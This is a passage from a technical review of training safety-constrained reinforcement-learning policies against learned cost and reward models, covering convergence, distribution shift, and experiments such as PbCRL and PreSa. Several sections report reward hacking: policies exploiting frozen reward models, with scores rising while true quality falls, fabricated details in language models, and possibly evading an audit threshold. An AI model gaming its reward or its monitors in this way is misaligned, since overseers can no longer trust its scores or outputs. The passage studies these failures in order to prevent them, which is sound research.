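Developers can add a bonus that raises the estimated reward of uncertain answers, so that the policy tries them. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that such bonuses usually depend on averages over the current policy's behaviour, which are hard to estimate from old data with limited coverage. This approach also conflicts with safety, because optimism about unknown costs would send the policy to places like B as well as to C. The upper confidence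 bound in CAL instead raises uncertain costs. If it added 0.6 to the estimates for B and C, the policy would stay in A from the start and never commit a violation, but would also never learn that C is safe.

RLSF's novelty rule doesn't resolve this conflict, because it doesn't send the policy anywhere new.

Exploration can also target errors in the cost model directly. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) does this for constraints inferred from demonstrations. One of its methods temporarily replaces the reward with an upper bound on the error in the estimated cost. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits, so the policy favors states it has rarely visited. The other method limits this search to policies that could still be the best. In the three-region problem, C's high reward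 would be a reason to include it in such a search.

Both methods were compared with four standard ways of exploring, including random actions, in four small grid worlds. The second method needed the fewest samples and reached similar final performance. In two of the grids, however, the inferred constraints never fully matched the real ones. Some forbidden squares offered no advantage to a policy that entered them, so the experts' paths gave no evidence that those squares were forbidden. Missing these constraints doesn't matter for the experts' task, but it could matter if a developer reused the cost model with a different reward.

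### Which model should learn faster

Joint training is easier to analyse if one model learns much faster than the other. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, sets out the standard conditions for two quantities that update together from noisy data. Applied to joint training, with x for the cost model's parameters and y for the policy's, the updates are

x ← x + a(n)[h(x, y) + noise]

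y ← y + b(n)[g(x, y) + noise].

Here n counts the updates, h and g give the average direction of each change, and a(n) and b(n) are step sizes. Both step sizes shrink slowly enough that their sums are infinite, but quickly enough that the sums of their squares are finite. The ratio b(n)/a(n) must also tend to zero, so the policy's steps become negligible compared with the cost model's.

If the cost model learns fast enough relative to the policy, the policy is almost stationary while the cost model trains, and the cost model has in effect settled by the time the policy changes. *Convergence rate of linear two-time-scale stochastic approximation* likens this to fixing the slow quantity and running the fast one forever. Joint training would then behave as if developers retrained the cost model to completion after every small change in the policy.

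Borkar's conditions also require the cost model to have a single stable solution for each fixed policy, and the policy to have a single stable end point when the cost model stays at its solution for the current policy. If these conditions hold and both sets of parameters stay bounded, the cost model and the policy both converge.

A small example shows why the ratio matters. Let p be the policy's true cost and x the cost model's estimate of it, both starting at zero, with a limit of 10. At each update,

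x ← x + a(p − x)

p ← p + b(10 − x),

so the estimate moves towards the true cost, and the policy takes more risk while the estimate is below the limit.

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.02, the cost model learns faster than the policy. After ten updates, the true cost is 1.9 and the estimate is 1.5. The true cost then rises slowly towards 10 without exceeding it. With the two rates swapped, the true cost after ten updates is 44, while the estimate is 4.1. The estimate doesn't pass 10 until the seventeenth update, when the true cost is 56. The policy then overcorrects because the estimate is also slow to fall. In this example, the swings disappear when a is at least four times b.

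Letting the policy learn faster than the critic isn't always harmful. Normally the critic learns faster, and the algorithm imitates policy iteration, a classic method that fully evaluates a policy, improves it, and repeats. In *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022) made the policy the faster learner, so the algorithm imitated value iteration, another classic method. They proved that it converges to a nearly optimal policy, and in experiments it performed about as well as the usual algorithm.

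The proof requires the algorithm to keep updating every combination of state and action, in a setting where the environment reports the cost of each step. When a cost model is trained alongside the policy, the policy may stop visiting some regions, and cost labels are scarce.

A fast cost model doesn't solve that last problem either. If no labels come from C, an estimate of 0 fits the data as well as an estimate of 0.9, so the cost model has no single solution. Borkar's paper extends the theory to cases with several solutions, but its conclusion is weaker. It describes the set of paths that training can follow in the long run, but not which one it will take.

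Limited labels also make it hard for the cost model to converge before the policy changes. If 5% of a policy's episodes are unsafe, developers need about 475 labelled episodes to estimate that rate with a standard error of one percentage point. To get the same precision after each of 1,000 policy updates, using only labels from the current policy, they would need 475,000 labelled episodes, about eight times the most labels that Ziegler and colleagues had for GPT-2.

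Training the cost model for more steps on the same labels doesn't help much. The theory assumes that each update brings new noise that averages out over time, but stored labels repeat the same errors every time the model trains on them. The cost model can quickly converge to fit the stored labels and still be wrong about the current policy. Developers who can't get labels faster have to slow down the policy's training, either by making smaller updates or by pausing it while they collect labels.

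### When a learned reward cannot train a second policy

The feedback loop can produce a good policy and a poor reward model together. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a policy (the sampler) and a reward model jointly, using preferences from a program with access to the true reward. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy (the relearner) from random starting weights. A relearning failure occurs when the sampler performs well but the relearner doesn't.

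Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a true reward for moving forward and a small penalty for effort. They collected 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds and varied the sampler's total training, up to 8 million steps. Because the number of comparisons was fixed, longer training meant more policy learning between rounds of labelling. The sampler trained for 20,000 steps per round when the total was 1 million, and 160,000 when it was 8 million. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each learned reward, for a total of 50 relearning runs.

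Longer training improved the sampler but made the relearners worse, possibly because it changed the range of behaviour in the labelled data. With 1 million steps, the compared segments covered a wide range of true rewards, but with 8 million they were concentrated among high rewards. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfitted to good running and had too little data on the stages between poor and good performance. A relearner starts with random movements, for which that reward model gives poor guidance.

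The sampler's score can't reveal this problem. The sampler learned from a series of reward models, and the early ones were trained on clumsy movements like those it was making at the time. By the last round it could run well, so the final reward model only had to score good running sensibly. A relearner uses only that final model throughout training.

They also tested whether the design of the reward model matters. Their "stay inside" environment is a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and the policy earns reward for staying in the inner half. Samplers rarely went outside, so few labels covered the outer half, and single reward networks sometimes gave squares there very high scores. Over 20 runs, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, every relearner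 did at least as well as its sampler, because averaging lowered the falsely high scores. Averaging made little difference to the samplers.

A cost model's equivalent of a false peak in reward is an underestimate in a region the sampler never visited. Fresh labels correct only the underestimates that the policy encounters, and a new policy with different starting weights or a different λ may encounter others. In the three-region problem, B's final estimate of 0.62 is high enough to keep a policy out of B at λ = 10, but B would score 4.9 for a policy trained at λ = 5, which would go there.

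Relearning doesn't always fail. In a simpler 10-by-10 grid, longer training didn't harm the relearners, although the learned reward moved further from the true one after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that all their tasks were simple and that larger systems may fail for other reasons. RLSF's cost functions also transferred successfully to a new robot. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports near-optimal new policies in three environments, although one deteriorated with much longer training.

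One remedy is to collect labels for behaviour that the policy hasn't produced. McKinney and colleagues mention earlier work in which Reddy and others asked people to judge varied, hypothetical runs. This method needs a model of the environment to generate the runs, but people can then label C, or a dangerous region like B, without the policy actually going there.

### Distribution shift under both schedules

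Training the reward or cost model first prevents the policy from choosing the training data but creates its own distribution shift, because the policy moves towards behaviour the finished model has never trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that more labels from the starting policy may not fix this. If the reward model can't represent human judgement perfectly, its best fit to one policy's answers differs from its best fit to another's. Training may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited labels.

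A cost model can also make large errors outside the range of its training data. Suppose the true cost is the square of a car's speed, and the cost model can only fit a straight line. For training speeds spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line is speed − 1/6. At a speed of 2, the model predicts a cost of about 1.83, but the true cost is 4. More labels spread evenly over the same range would not reduce this error, because the best-fitting line would stay the same.

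The usual remedy is to collect fresh labels after a certain amount of policy training. If developers do this too often, they don't make full use of the labels they already have. If they wait too long, the policy moves into areas where the model is unreliable, as the HalfCheetah results illustrate.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated relabelling on a small language model with 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a much larger reward model judged the answers in place of humans, and a new small reward model trained on the resulting preferences. The policy then trained against the small reward model for 6,000 steps. Overoptimisation occurs when the policy's score from the small reward model keeps rising while its score from the larger one stops improving or falls.

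In the first round, the judge's scores collapsed to negative values for policies that moved far from the starting model. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive at similar distances, but the gains had slowed after the third round and some overoptimisation remained. Keeping the preferences from every round worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Old labels describe behaviour that the current policy no longer produces, and HalfCheetah's longest runs had little of this information.

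The best results came from restarting the policy from the original model in every round. Each restart is a mild version of the relearning test, since a policy that has not trained against any earlier reward model has to learn from the latest one. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, which they attribute to a loss of variety in its answers. A policy that has exploited a reward model can therefore stay damaged even after better labels fix the reward model. Blending the previous policy's weights with earlier ones helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs.

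These experiments measured rewards, not safety costs, and used a simulated judge. They also alternated between training a reward model to completion and training the policy, whereas some newer methods update both models at every step. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a shift in the field towards such joint updates. Its method uses the reward model to score a group of the policy's current answers, discards the ambiguous ones, and trains the reward model on the rest as good or bad examples. The answers are always current, but their labels come from the reward model itself. A cost model trained this way could confidently mislabel B as safe and then train on that label, so the policy's visits to B would not correct the mistake.

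## How a finished and frozen cost model still fails

In staged training, nobody corrects the cost model after the policy starts to learn, so any underestimate that the policy finds outside the labelled data lasts until training ends. The possible damage depends on how accurate the cost model is on the labelled data, how far the policy moves from that data and how long the task lasts.

### A bound on the error in total cost

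Let e(s, a) be the size of the cost model's error for a state s and action a, and let ε be its average over the training data. Write D(s, a) for the share of the training data that each state and action makes up, and P(s, a) for its share of the policy's time, with later steps discounted as usual. Let κ be the largest value of

P(s, a) / D(s, a)

over all states and actions. If κ is 20, the policy visits no case more than 20 times as often as the data did. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (2021) uses the same ratio, under the name concentrability coefficient, to measure how well stored data covers an expert's behaviour.

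The estimated and true totals can then differ by at most κε/(1 − γ), because

|Ĉ(π) − C(π)| ≤ (sum of P × e) / (1 − γ) ≤ κ × (sum of D × e) / (1 − γ) = κε / (1 − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum of the weights on all steps, 1 + γ + γ² + …. The first inequality allows for the case where all the errors have the same sign. The second replaces each P with its largest possible value, κD.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1 for κ = 1 and 20 for κ = 20. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the highest possible total at this γ is 100. At κ = 20, a cost model with an average test error of 0.01 could therefore misestimate the total by up to a fifth of its range.

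Suppose a cost model for driving is exact on 95% of its data and 0.2 too low on the other 5%, which consists of close overtakes. Its average error is 0.01. A policy that spends all its time on close overtakes encounters them 20 times as often as they appear in the data. Because of this distribution shift, the error affects every step, and the policy's estimated total cost over 100 steps is 0.2 × 100 = 20 too low.

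The bound also grows with the length of the task. For ε = 0.01, it takes these values:

| Discount factor γ | Combined weight of all steps | Bound at κ = 1 | Bound at κ = 5 | Bound at κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 200 |

The top row applies to a language model that gives one answer to one prompt, as in Safe RLHF. The lower rows apply to robots and cars, where small errors add up over many steps. A limit of one collision per drive stays the same however long the drive is, so the accumulated error matters more on longer drives. It would matter no more than on short drives if the limit rose in proportion to the drive's length.

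Longer tasks can also increase κ. Suppose only one sequence of 60 moves leads to a state, and the new policy is 5% more likely to make each move than the policies that supplied the data. The new policy then reaches that state about 19 times as often, since 1.05⁶⁰ ≈ 19. *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025) explains that distribution shift can also enlarge the errors that critics pass back from later steps to earlier ones.

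Some training methods limit κ. If a system generates n answers and keeps the one with the best score, no answer can become more than n times as likely as before, so κ is at most n. A penalty for drifting from the starting model also limits κ, to at most the factor e^(q(1 + λ)) given earlier, which is about 20 at q = 1 and λ = 2. A higher λ therefore lets the policy move further from the labelled behaviour, even though λ is meant to make the policy safer.

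If the data never covered a case that the policy visits, κ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The error is still finite if costs are finite. If the policy spends 2% of its time in such cases, with γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, they add at most 0.02 × 100 = 2 to the error in the total cost.

### Why low average error is not enough

A low ε doesn't by itself ensure that the policy stays within the limit, or that it earns nearly as much as the best policy that meets the limit (low regret). To ensure either, κ must also be small for the policies that training might choose.

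In a task with 10,000 combinations of state and action, all equally common in the data, a cost model with an average error of ε = 0.01 could be completely wrong on 100 of them, predicting a cost of 0 when the true cost is 1. A policy that stayed among those 100 combinations for 100 steps would have an estimated total cost of 0 and a true total of 100. To guarantee an error of at most 1 in the total for every possible policy, including one that repeats a single action in a single state, developers would need an average error of one in a million.

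This is a worst case. The 100 errors might involve actions that earn nothing, which the policy has no reason to choose. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) examines how the location of reward errors matters in language-model training by comparing reward models that misrank only the best answers with others that misrank only the worst. If the errors are among the best answers, performance can look acceptable while the policy stays close to its starting point, then collapse as the policy moves further away. If the reward model ranks the top 10% of answers correctly, the policy soon performs almost as well as it could, even when the reward model misgrades the rest.

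In constrained training, the answers that matter most are those with a high reward and a low estimated cost. If the cost model rates a harmful answer as safe, the error is far more dangerous when users like the answer than when it is useless to them, because errors on useless answers may have little effect on the policy. An accuracy figure averaged over ordinary answers, such as the 95.62% in the first round of Safe RLHF, doesn't distinguish between these errors.

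Developers can make a frozen model safer to use by training the policy more cautiously. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a policy can learn from a fixed set of preferences to do nearly as well as a chosen target policy, if the data covers the target policy's behaviour well enough. The data doesn't have to cover other behaviour, because the method trains the policy against the least favourable reward consistent with the preferences. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. The equivalent for a safety constraint would be to assume the highest cost consistent with the labels.

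*Mitigating Covariate Shift* has a similar result for policies that plan in a simulator learned from stored data. With a penalty for uncertainty, a policy's shortfall depends only on how uncertain the simulator is about the behaviour of a good policy. But the guarantee contains the factor 6H² + 2H, where H is the number of steps. This factor is 60,200 for a task of 100 steps, so the uncertainty has to be tiny for the guarantee to be useful in a long task. Caution can also make the policy useless, as the experiments with conservative critics showed.

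### Frozen reward models in early experiments

The best-known examples of frozen models failing involve reward models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model and a policy together. An evaluator compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips while the policy learned. In one ablation, the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the beginning, 700 for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. A program with access to the true reward made every judgement.

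Policies trained on the early comparisons performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they kept up endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues explain that a policy meets different situations as it learns, and that the reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early comparisons. A policy loses most points at Pong early in training, so the early clips probably showed many missed balls and few points won.

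The Pong experiment is evidence against freezing a model trained on a very narrow set of comparisons, but only weak evidence against staged training in general. Developers who train a cost model first would normally use behaviour from more capable policies. Christiano and colleagues did some pretraining of the reward model themselves in the Atari games, because a policy trained against an untrained reward model might learn bad behaviour that it can't unlearn.

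Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested frozen models trained on much better data. They first trained policies and reward models together on nine Atari games, starting from human demonstrations. A program that followed the game score supplied 6,800 judgements per game, 500 at the start and the rest during training. The researchers then froze the reward model from each game's most successful run and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

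The new policy did not do significantly better than joint training in any game, although a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The reward model's scores rose dramatically while the real game scores collapsed, because the policy had found behaviour that the model wrongly rated highly. Joint training sometimes had temporary drops of this kind, especially with noisy labels, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback.

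These frozen models were trained on both clumsy and skilled play, so varied labels don't always prevent exploitation. But the paper reports a severe drop in only three of the nine games, all of which are hard for a policy to explore without demonstrations. How the models were chosen may also have contributed. Ibarz and colleagues picked each one because its own policy had played well, and McKinney and colleagues later found that a reward model can produce a good policy in joint training and still fail to train a second one.

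In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) concluded from these two sets of experiments, which they called preliminary, that a policy learns to exploit a frozen reward model and that, without new feedback, nobody can fix the loopholes it finds. They therefore recommended collecting feedback online, while the policy trains, to keep the reward model suited to the policy's current behaviour and let the user correct exploits.

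Leike and colleagues' recommendation is less complete for safety. Their chart of problems and remedies lists online feedback as a possible answer to distribution shift and reward hacking, but not to unacceptable outcomes, such as a robot injuring someone. A policy has to learn about these outcomes without causing them, and if it is driving a car on a real road, the first example of an exploit could be a crash. So they suggest, among other things, feedback on behaviour that the policy did not produce, which developers can collect before policy training.

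None of these experiments used a frozen safety cost, but Li, Ruan and Geng later compared frozen and updated versions of their own cost model.

### Recent measurements with fixed reward models

The most detailed recent measurements come from Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small language models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, against reward models that stayed fixed. Two larger reward models provided a separate "gold" score that stood in for true quality, and another family of language models checked that score. The measure of over-optimisation was

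1 − (rise in gold score) / (rise in the fixed reward model's score).

A value of 0 means all the apparent improvement is real, and 1 means none of it is. After 600 training steps, the value was between 0.41 and 0.66, depending on the policy and the reward model. In one run it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The gold score in that run peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so almost none of the later gains in the reward model's score were real. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell slightly after its peak.

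A plateau is tolerable for a reward, since the policy is no worse than before, but it may not be tolerable for a cost. Suppose a policy starts with an estimated and true cost of 30, and training brings the estimate down to a limit of 20. If 41% of that fall appeared only in the estimate, the true cost would be 24.1, and at 66% it would be 26.6. In both cases the policy would be safer than when it started but still over the limit.

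The policies' behaviour depended on what each fixed reward model had wrongly learned to favour. The researchers tested this by asking the policies about roughly 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. One reward model tended to score confident, specific answers highly, and policies trained against it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Policies trained against another reward model invented details in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually by explaining how to look up the answer. Both reward models were 79.8% accurate on held-out preferences.

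More data made the fixed models harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues measured this by generating 64 answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. The share of the gain that was unreal fell from 42% with reward models trained on 5,000 preference pairs to 25% with 20,000 pairs and 17% with 80,000. This supports putting more work into the model before policy training, though the extra data didn't eliminate the unreal gain.

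Higher accuracy in tests doesn't always carry over to policy training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments on reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These models beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, once a policy trained against them.

True quality can also fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives an example in which the reward came from a fixed rubric, a list of criteria for grading each answer. A policy was trained on medical questions and tested on a separate set of harder health questions, where its true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. That score had declined by step 600, while the training score on the same answers kept rising, eventually to 72%. In a similar test on science questions, the true score fell by 22 points from its peak.

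An imperfect score doesn't have to cause such a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites theory that allows several patterns, including steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery. The result depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that training reinforces.

Updating the model isn't always enough to stop over-optimisation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), one reward model learned only from a stronger expert model's numerical scores. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 training steps in every round, even though each update brought the reward model back into line with the expert. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments was significantly more robust. A reward model is frozen between updates, so its robustness determines how long the policy can safely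 train before the next one.

Wang and colleagues also tried leaving the reward model frozen and auditing a share of the policy's answers. An audited answer received its gold score instead of the reward model's score, and a penalty was subtracted if the reward model had overrated it by too much. They kept the expected penalty constant, so each penalty was larger when audits were rarer. Without audits, judges preferred the final policy's answers to the starting policy's 66.6% of the time. Auditing 2% of answers raised this only to 67.2%, and auditing 20% raised it to 71.4%.

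A targeted method did best, with a win rate of 73.1%. It audited an answer when the main reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model did, which happened for 8.2% of answers. The policy may have learned to stay just below the threshold for an audit, but this could have been chance. Training on the lower of the two reward models' scores gave a win rate of 61.4%, which was worse than using no audits.

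Audits would be expensive if people had to do them. Each run produced 307,200 answers. The targeted method needed about 25,000 judgements per run, and randomly auditing 20% of the answers needed about 61,000. Safe RLHF collected 31,335 comparisons in its whole first round.

### Learning the policy directly from labels

One way to avoid the problems of a frozen cost model is to do without it. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, argue that small errors in learned rewards and costs add up over long tasks, which makes the staged method of Safe RLHF less suitable for robots than for chatbots. Their alternative, PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment), trains the policy directly on stored behaviour, using safety labels and preference pairs that show which of two segments achieves more of the task.

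PreSa first trains a reference policy to imitate all the stored segments. It then gives each segment a score,

ψ = β × (sum over steps of log[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]),

which is high if the policy in training, π, is more likely than the reference policy to take the segment's actions. The constant β sets the scale. Let z be the average score and let y be +1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one. The safety constraint is

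average of σ(y(ψ − z)) ≥ δ.

If the average score is 1, a safe segment that scores 4 and an unsafe one that scores −2 each contribute σ(3) ≈ 0.95, which was the value of δ in one group of tasks. To meet the constraint, the policy has to make the actions in safe segments more likely and those in unsafe segments less likely. A second loss makes preferred segments more likely than the rejected ones, and a Lagrange multiplier balances this loss against the constraint.

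PreSa removes the cost model, so developers can't test one before policy training or reuse it for another robot. They also can't change the cost limit without new labels, because the limit affects PreSa only through the rule for labeling a segment unsafe.

Gong and colleagues compared PreSa with a staged baseline that learned reward and cost models from feedback, then trained a policy with the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a method for learning from stored data. They scaled costs so that the limit was 1. On 17 representative tasks, they report average costs of 0.78 for PreSa and 1.50 for the baseline in SafetyGym (simulated robots), 0.29 and 1.71 in BulletGym (also robots), and 0.44 and 1.28 in MetaDrive (driving). However, PreSa's ten individual SafetyGym results average 0.89, not the reported 0.78. The results for all 38 tasks are less favourable. Each cell below gives the average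 cost followed by the average reward.

| Group | Tasks | PreSa | Staged baseline | CDT with true rewards and costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 21 | 1.23 / 0.25 | 1.70 / 0.32 | 1.06 / 0.54 |
| BulletGym | 8 | 0.81 / 0.41 | 1.49 / 0.59 | 1.04 / 0.68 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 0.51 / 0.32 | 1.25 / 0.37 | 0.80 / 0.42 |

PreSa was safer than the staged baseline in all three task groups, but it still exceeded the limit on average in SafetyGym. It met the limit on 31 of 38 tasks, while the baseline met it on 12. PreSa also earned less reward than the baseline in every group, and the gap was largest in BulletGym.

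Gong and colleagues also tested the methods with real human feedback on two simulated driving tasks. People labelled stored drives, then judged the finished policies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 87% of PreSa's drives at an intersection as safe, compared with 70% for the staged baseline. For a U-turn, the figures were 83% and 55%. In this test, PreSa also did better at completing the tasks. The test used only ten drives per method with each of three random seeds.

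A third method in the human test learned directly from overall preferences, without separate safety labels. Its drives were safe 80% and 73% of the time, so it also beat the staged baseline. Separate safety labels therefore helped PreSa, but they can't be the reason the staged baseline came last, since it had them too.

The last column of the table gives CDT's results with the true rewards and costs, which tests whether errors in the learned models caused the staged baseline's failures. CDT met the limit on 21 tasks with the true values, compared with 12 for the version that had to learn them. The true values also lowered the average cost by 0.64 in SafetyGym and 0.45 in each of the other groups, so learned-model error probably accounts for much of the gap. But a perfect cost model would not have made this policy learner safe, because even with the true values CDT exceeded the limit on average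 in two of the three groups, and on 13 of the 26 tasks where the staged baseline exceeded it.

Another comparison also points to the policy learner. A policy that imitated only the stored runs that met the true cost limit had average costs of 0.75, 0.82 and 0.58 in the three groups, all within the limit. In SafetyGym it was safer than PreSa and earned more reward. Imitation keeps the policy close to behaviour known to be safe, but choosing those runs required the true costs that a learned cost model is meant to replace.

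PreSa can also suffer from distribution shift. Gong and colleagues prove that a policy's average safety score on N stored segments is close to its average on new segments from the same source, with an error that shrinks as 1/√N. They conclude that a policy that scores well on the data will remain safe in use. The proof doesn't support that conclusion, because a finished policy can reach states that are rare or absent in the stored data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a similar weakness in direct preference optimisation, a common way to train language models on preferences without a reward model. Policies trained this way also deteriorate when they move far from their starting point.

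Bad labels also remain a problem. When Gong and colleagues flipped 30% of the safety labels, PreSa's cost rose from 0.09 to 1.49 on one BulletGym task and from 0.72 to 1.41 on another, but stayed within the limit on the other two tasks tested. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a separate reward model can be better when labels are scarce or assumptions about people's preferences may be wrong. A separate cost model also lets developers use new safety labels to correct the policy's cost estimates while the policy is still learning.

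## Pretraining the cost model and correcting it during policy learning

A developer who pretrains a cost model and keeps updating it can use most of the labels before policy learning starts and save some for the behaviour the policy then produces. Li and colleagues designed Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL) around this schedule and tested it on simulated robots, driving and a small language model.

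### How PbCRL spends its labels

In the robot and driving tasks, PbCRL has a budget of 20,000 queries. Each query covers two runs of the task, and the evaluator states which run is safer and whether each one is safe. The evaluator is a program with access to the true cost. The first 18,000 queries train the cost model before policy learning starts. The other 2,000 correct it afterwards, in a loop:

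1. The current policy collects new runs.
2. In every Kth round, the evaluator labels a small batch of those runs, and the new labels join the old ones.
3. In the same round, the program adjusts the cost model's loss to fit the new labels, and the cost model trains further on random samples from the whole store.
4. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy and the multiplier λ, using the estimated costs.

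New queries make up at most a tenth of the store, so a training batch of 512 contains at most about 51 of them. The cost model therefore keeps training on older dangers, but the new labels correct it only gradually.

The pretraining runs came from a policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian on the true cost. A developer who needs a learned cost wouldn't have such a policy, and would have to use runs from earlier systems or from people. The pretrained model therefore probably had better coverage of good, safe behaviour in the experiments than it would in practice.

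### Why comparisons understate rare, large costs

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 5 between two estimated costs gives a probability of 0.993, and a difference of 10 gives 0.99995. So once the cost model has separated a bad run from a good one by about 5, training does little to separate them further, however bad the bad run was.

Suppose nine runs in ten cost 10 and the tenth costs 130. The average cost is 22, which is over the limit of 20. A cost model with its zero point at the limit could score each of the nine good runs at −1 and the bad one at 4. It would rank and label every run correctly, but the average score would be −0.5, so the policy would pass even though its average cost is over the limit.

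Li and colleagues expect costs like these in robot tasks because one failure leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit one obstacle is often in a bad position and soon hits another.

Their remedy is a dead zone, a gap that the cost model should leave between the safety boundary and the scores of unsafe runs. The loss for a single safety label becomes

−log σ(−Ĉ) for a safe run

−log σ(Ĉ − δ) for an unsafe run,

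where δ is the width of the gap, set to 1 during pretraining. With δ = 0 this is the safety term from Safe RLHF. If an unsafe run has a score of 1, the ordinary term pushes the score up with a force of 0.27, and the dead zone raises that force to 0.50. At a score of 3, the forces are 0.05 and 0.12.

The researchers prove that the dead zone leaves unsafe runs with higher scores than the ordinary term would, from the same starting point. By the same reasoning, this term acting alone can raise an unsafe score by at most δ. In the example, a dead zone of 1 could raise the unsafe run's score from 4 to 5, and the average would still be negative, at −0.4. The average rises more when unsafe runs are common. If four runs in ten are unsafe, raising each of their scores by 1 raises the average by 0.4.

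The loss also includes a term that favors spread-out scores from the cost model, because a policy learns little from scores that are nearly equal. On the Goal task, where a robot must reach targets without hitting obstacles, removing this term left the final cost almost unchanged. But halfway through training, the policy's cost was 24.8 without the term and 18.4 with it, against a limit of 20. Setting the term's weight to ten times the chosen value cut the final return (the total reward per run) from 23.4 to 6.5.

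### Recalibrating the dead zone

A gap of 1 may suit the pretraining runs but not the policy's later behaviour. In each update, the program therefore compares the share of runs in the new batch that the cost model scores above zero with the share that the evaluator marked unsafe. If the evaluator marks 15 of 50 runs unsafe and the cost model scores only 10 above zero, the model is underestimating danger, so δ should rise. If the model scores 20 above zero, δ should fall.

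This calibration uses only safe and unsafe labels, not the true cost of any run, so it can't detect an error in the size of a cost. In the example with one very bad run in ten, the cost model and the evaluator each flag one run in ten. Because the rates match, δ doesn't change, even though the estimated average is on the wrong side of the limit.

### Results against other cost models

Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with RLSF, which trains a safe-or-unsafe classifier alongside the policy, and with a baseline that learns costs by the standard Bradley–Terry method. All three had 20,000 queries. The table also includes a policy trained on the true cost. Each cell gives the true cost, then the return, averaged over five runs.

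| Task | Cost limit | True cost known | PbCRL | RLSF | Bradley–Terry baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 / 2,619 | 4.66 / 2,367 | 3.26 / 2,084 | 5.58 / 2,494 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 / 3,057 | 4.62 / 2,659 | 3.66 / 2,415 | 4.91 / 2,807 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 / 5,876 | 4.85 / 5,247 | 4.05 / 4,816 | 5.89 / 5,948 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 / 23.50 | 18.50 / 23.41 | 8.20 / 5.78 | 26.97 / 24.26 |
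| Push | 35 | 36.17 / 4.77 | 34.86 / 3.20 | 20.05 / 1.07 | 41.85 / 4.09 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 / 8.96 | 37.51 / 8.73 | 4.26 / −2.01 | 50.78 / 9.01 |

PbCRL met the limit on average in all six tasks, while the Bradley–Terry baseline exceeded it in five. PbCRL's margins were sometimes thin. On Push, its average was 0.14 below the limit, with a spread of 3.13 across runs. With the limit set to 20 in every task, PbCRL slightly exceeded it in HalfCheetah and Push, and the baseline exceeded it in all six.

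RLSF was too cautious. On Button, its cost model estimated the policy's cost at 78.04, nearly twice the limit, when the true cost was 4.26. The policy therefore kept giving up reward to reduce a cost that was already low. Chirra and colleagues had much better results on a similar Goal task, where their evaluator labelled every step instead of whole runs and so did not mislabel harmless steps. Although RLSF's policy and cost model learned together, the policy did not end up exploiting underestimates of the cost.

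The Bradley–Terry baseline makes the opposite error. On Button, its policy met the learned constraint, with an estimated cost of −0.51 against a learned limit of 0, but the policy's true cost was 50.78. The baseline's cost model was more accurate than PbCRL's on Button, at 82% compared with 80%.

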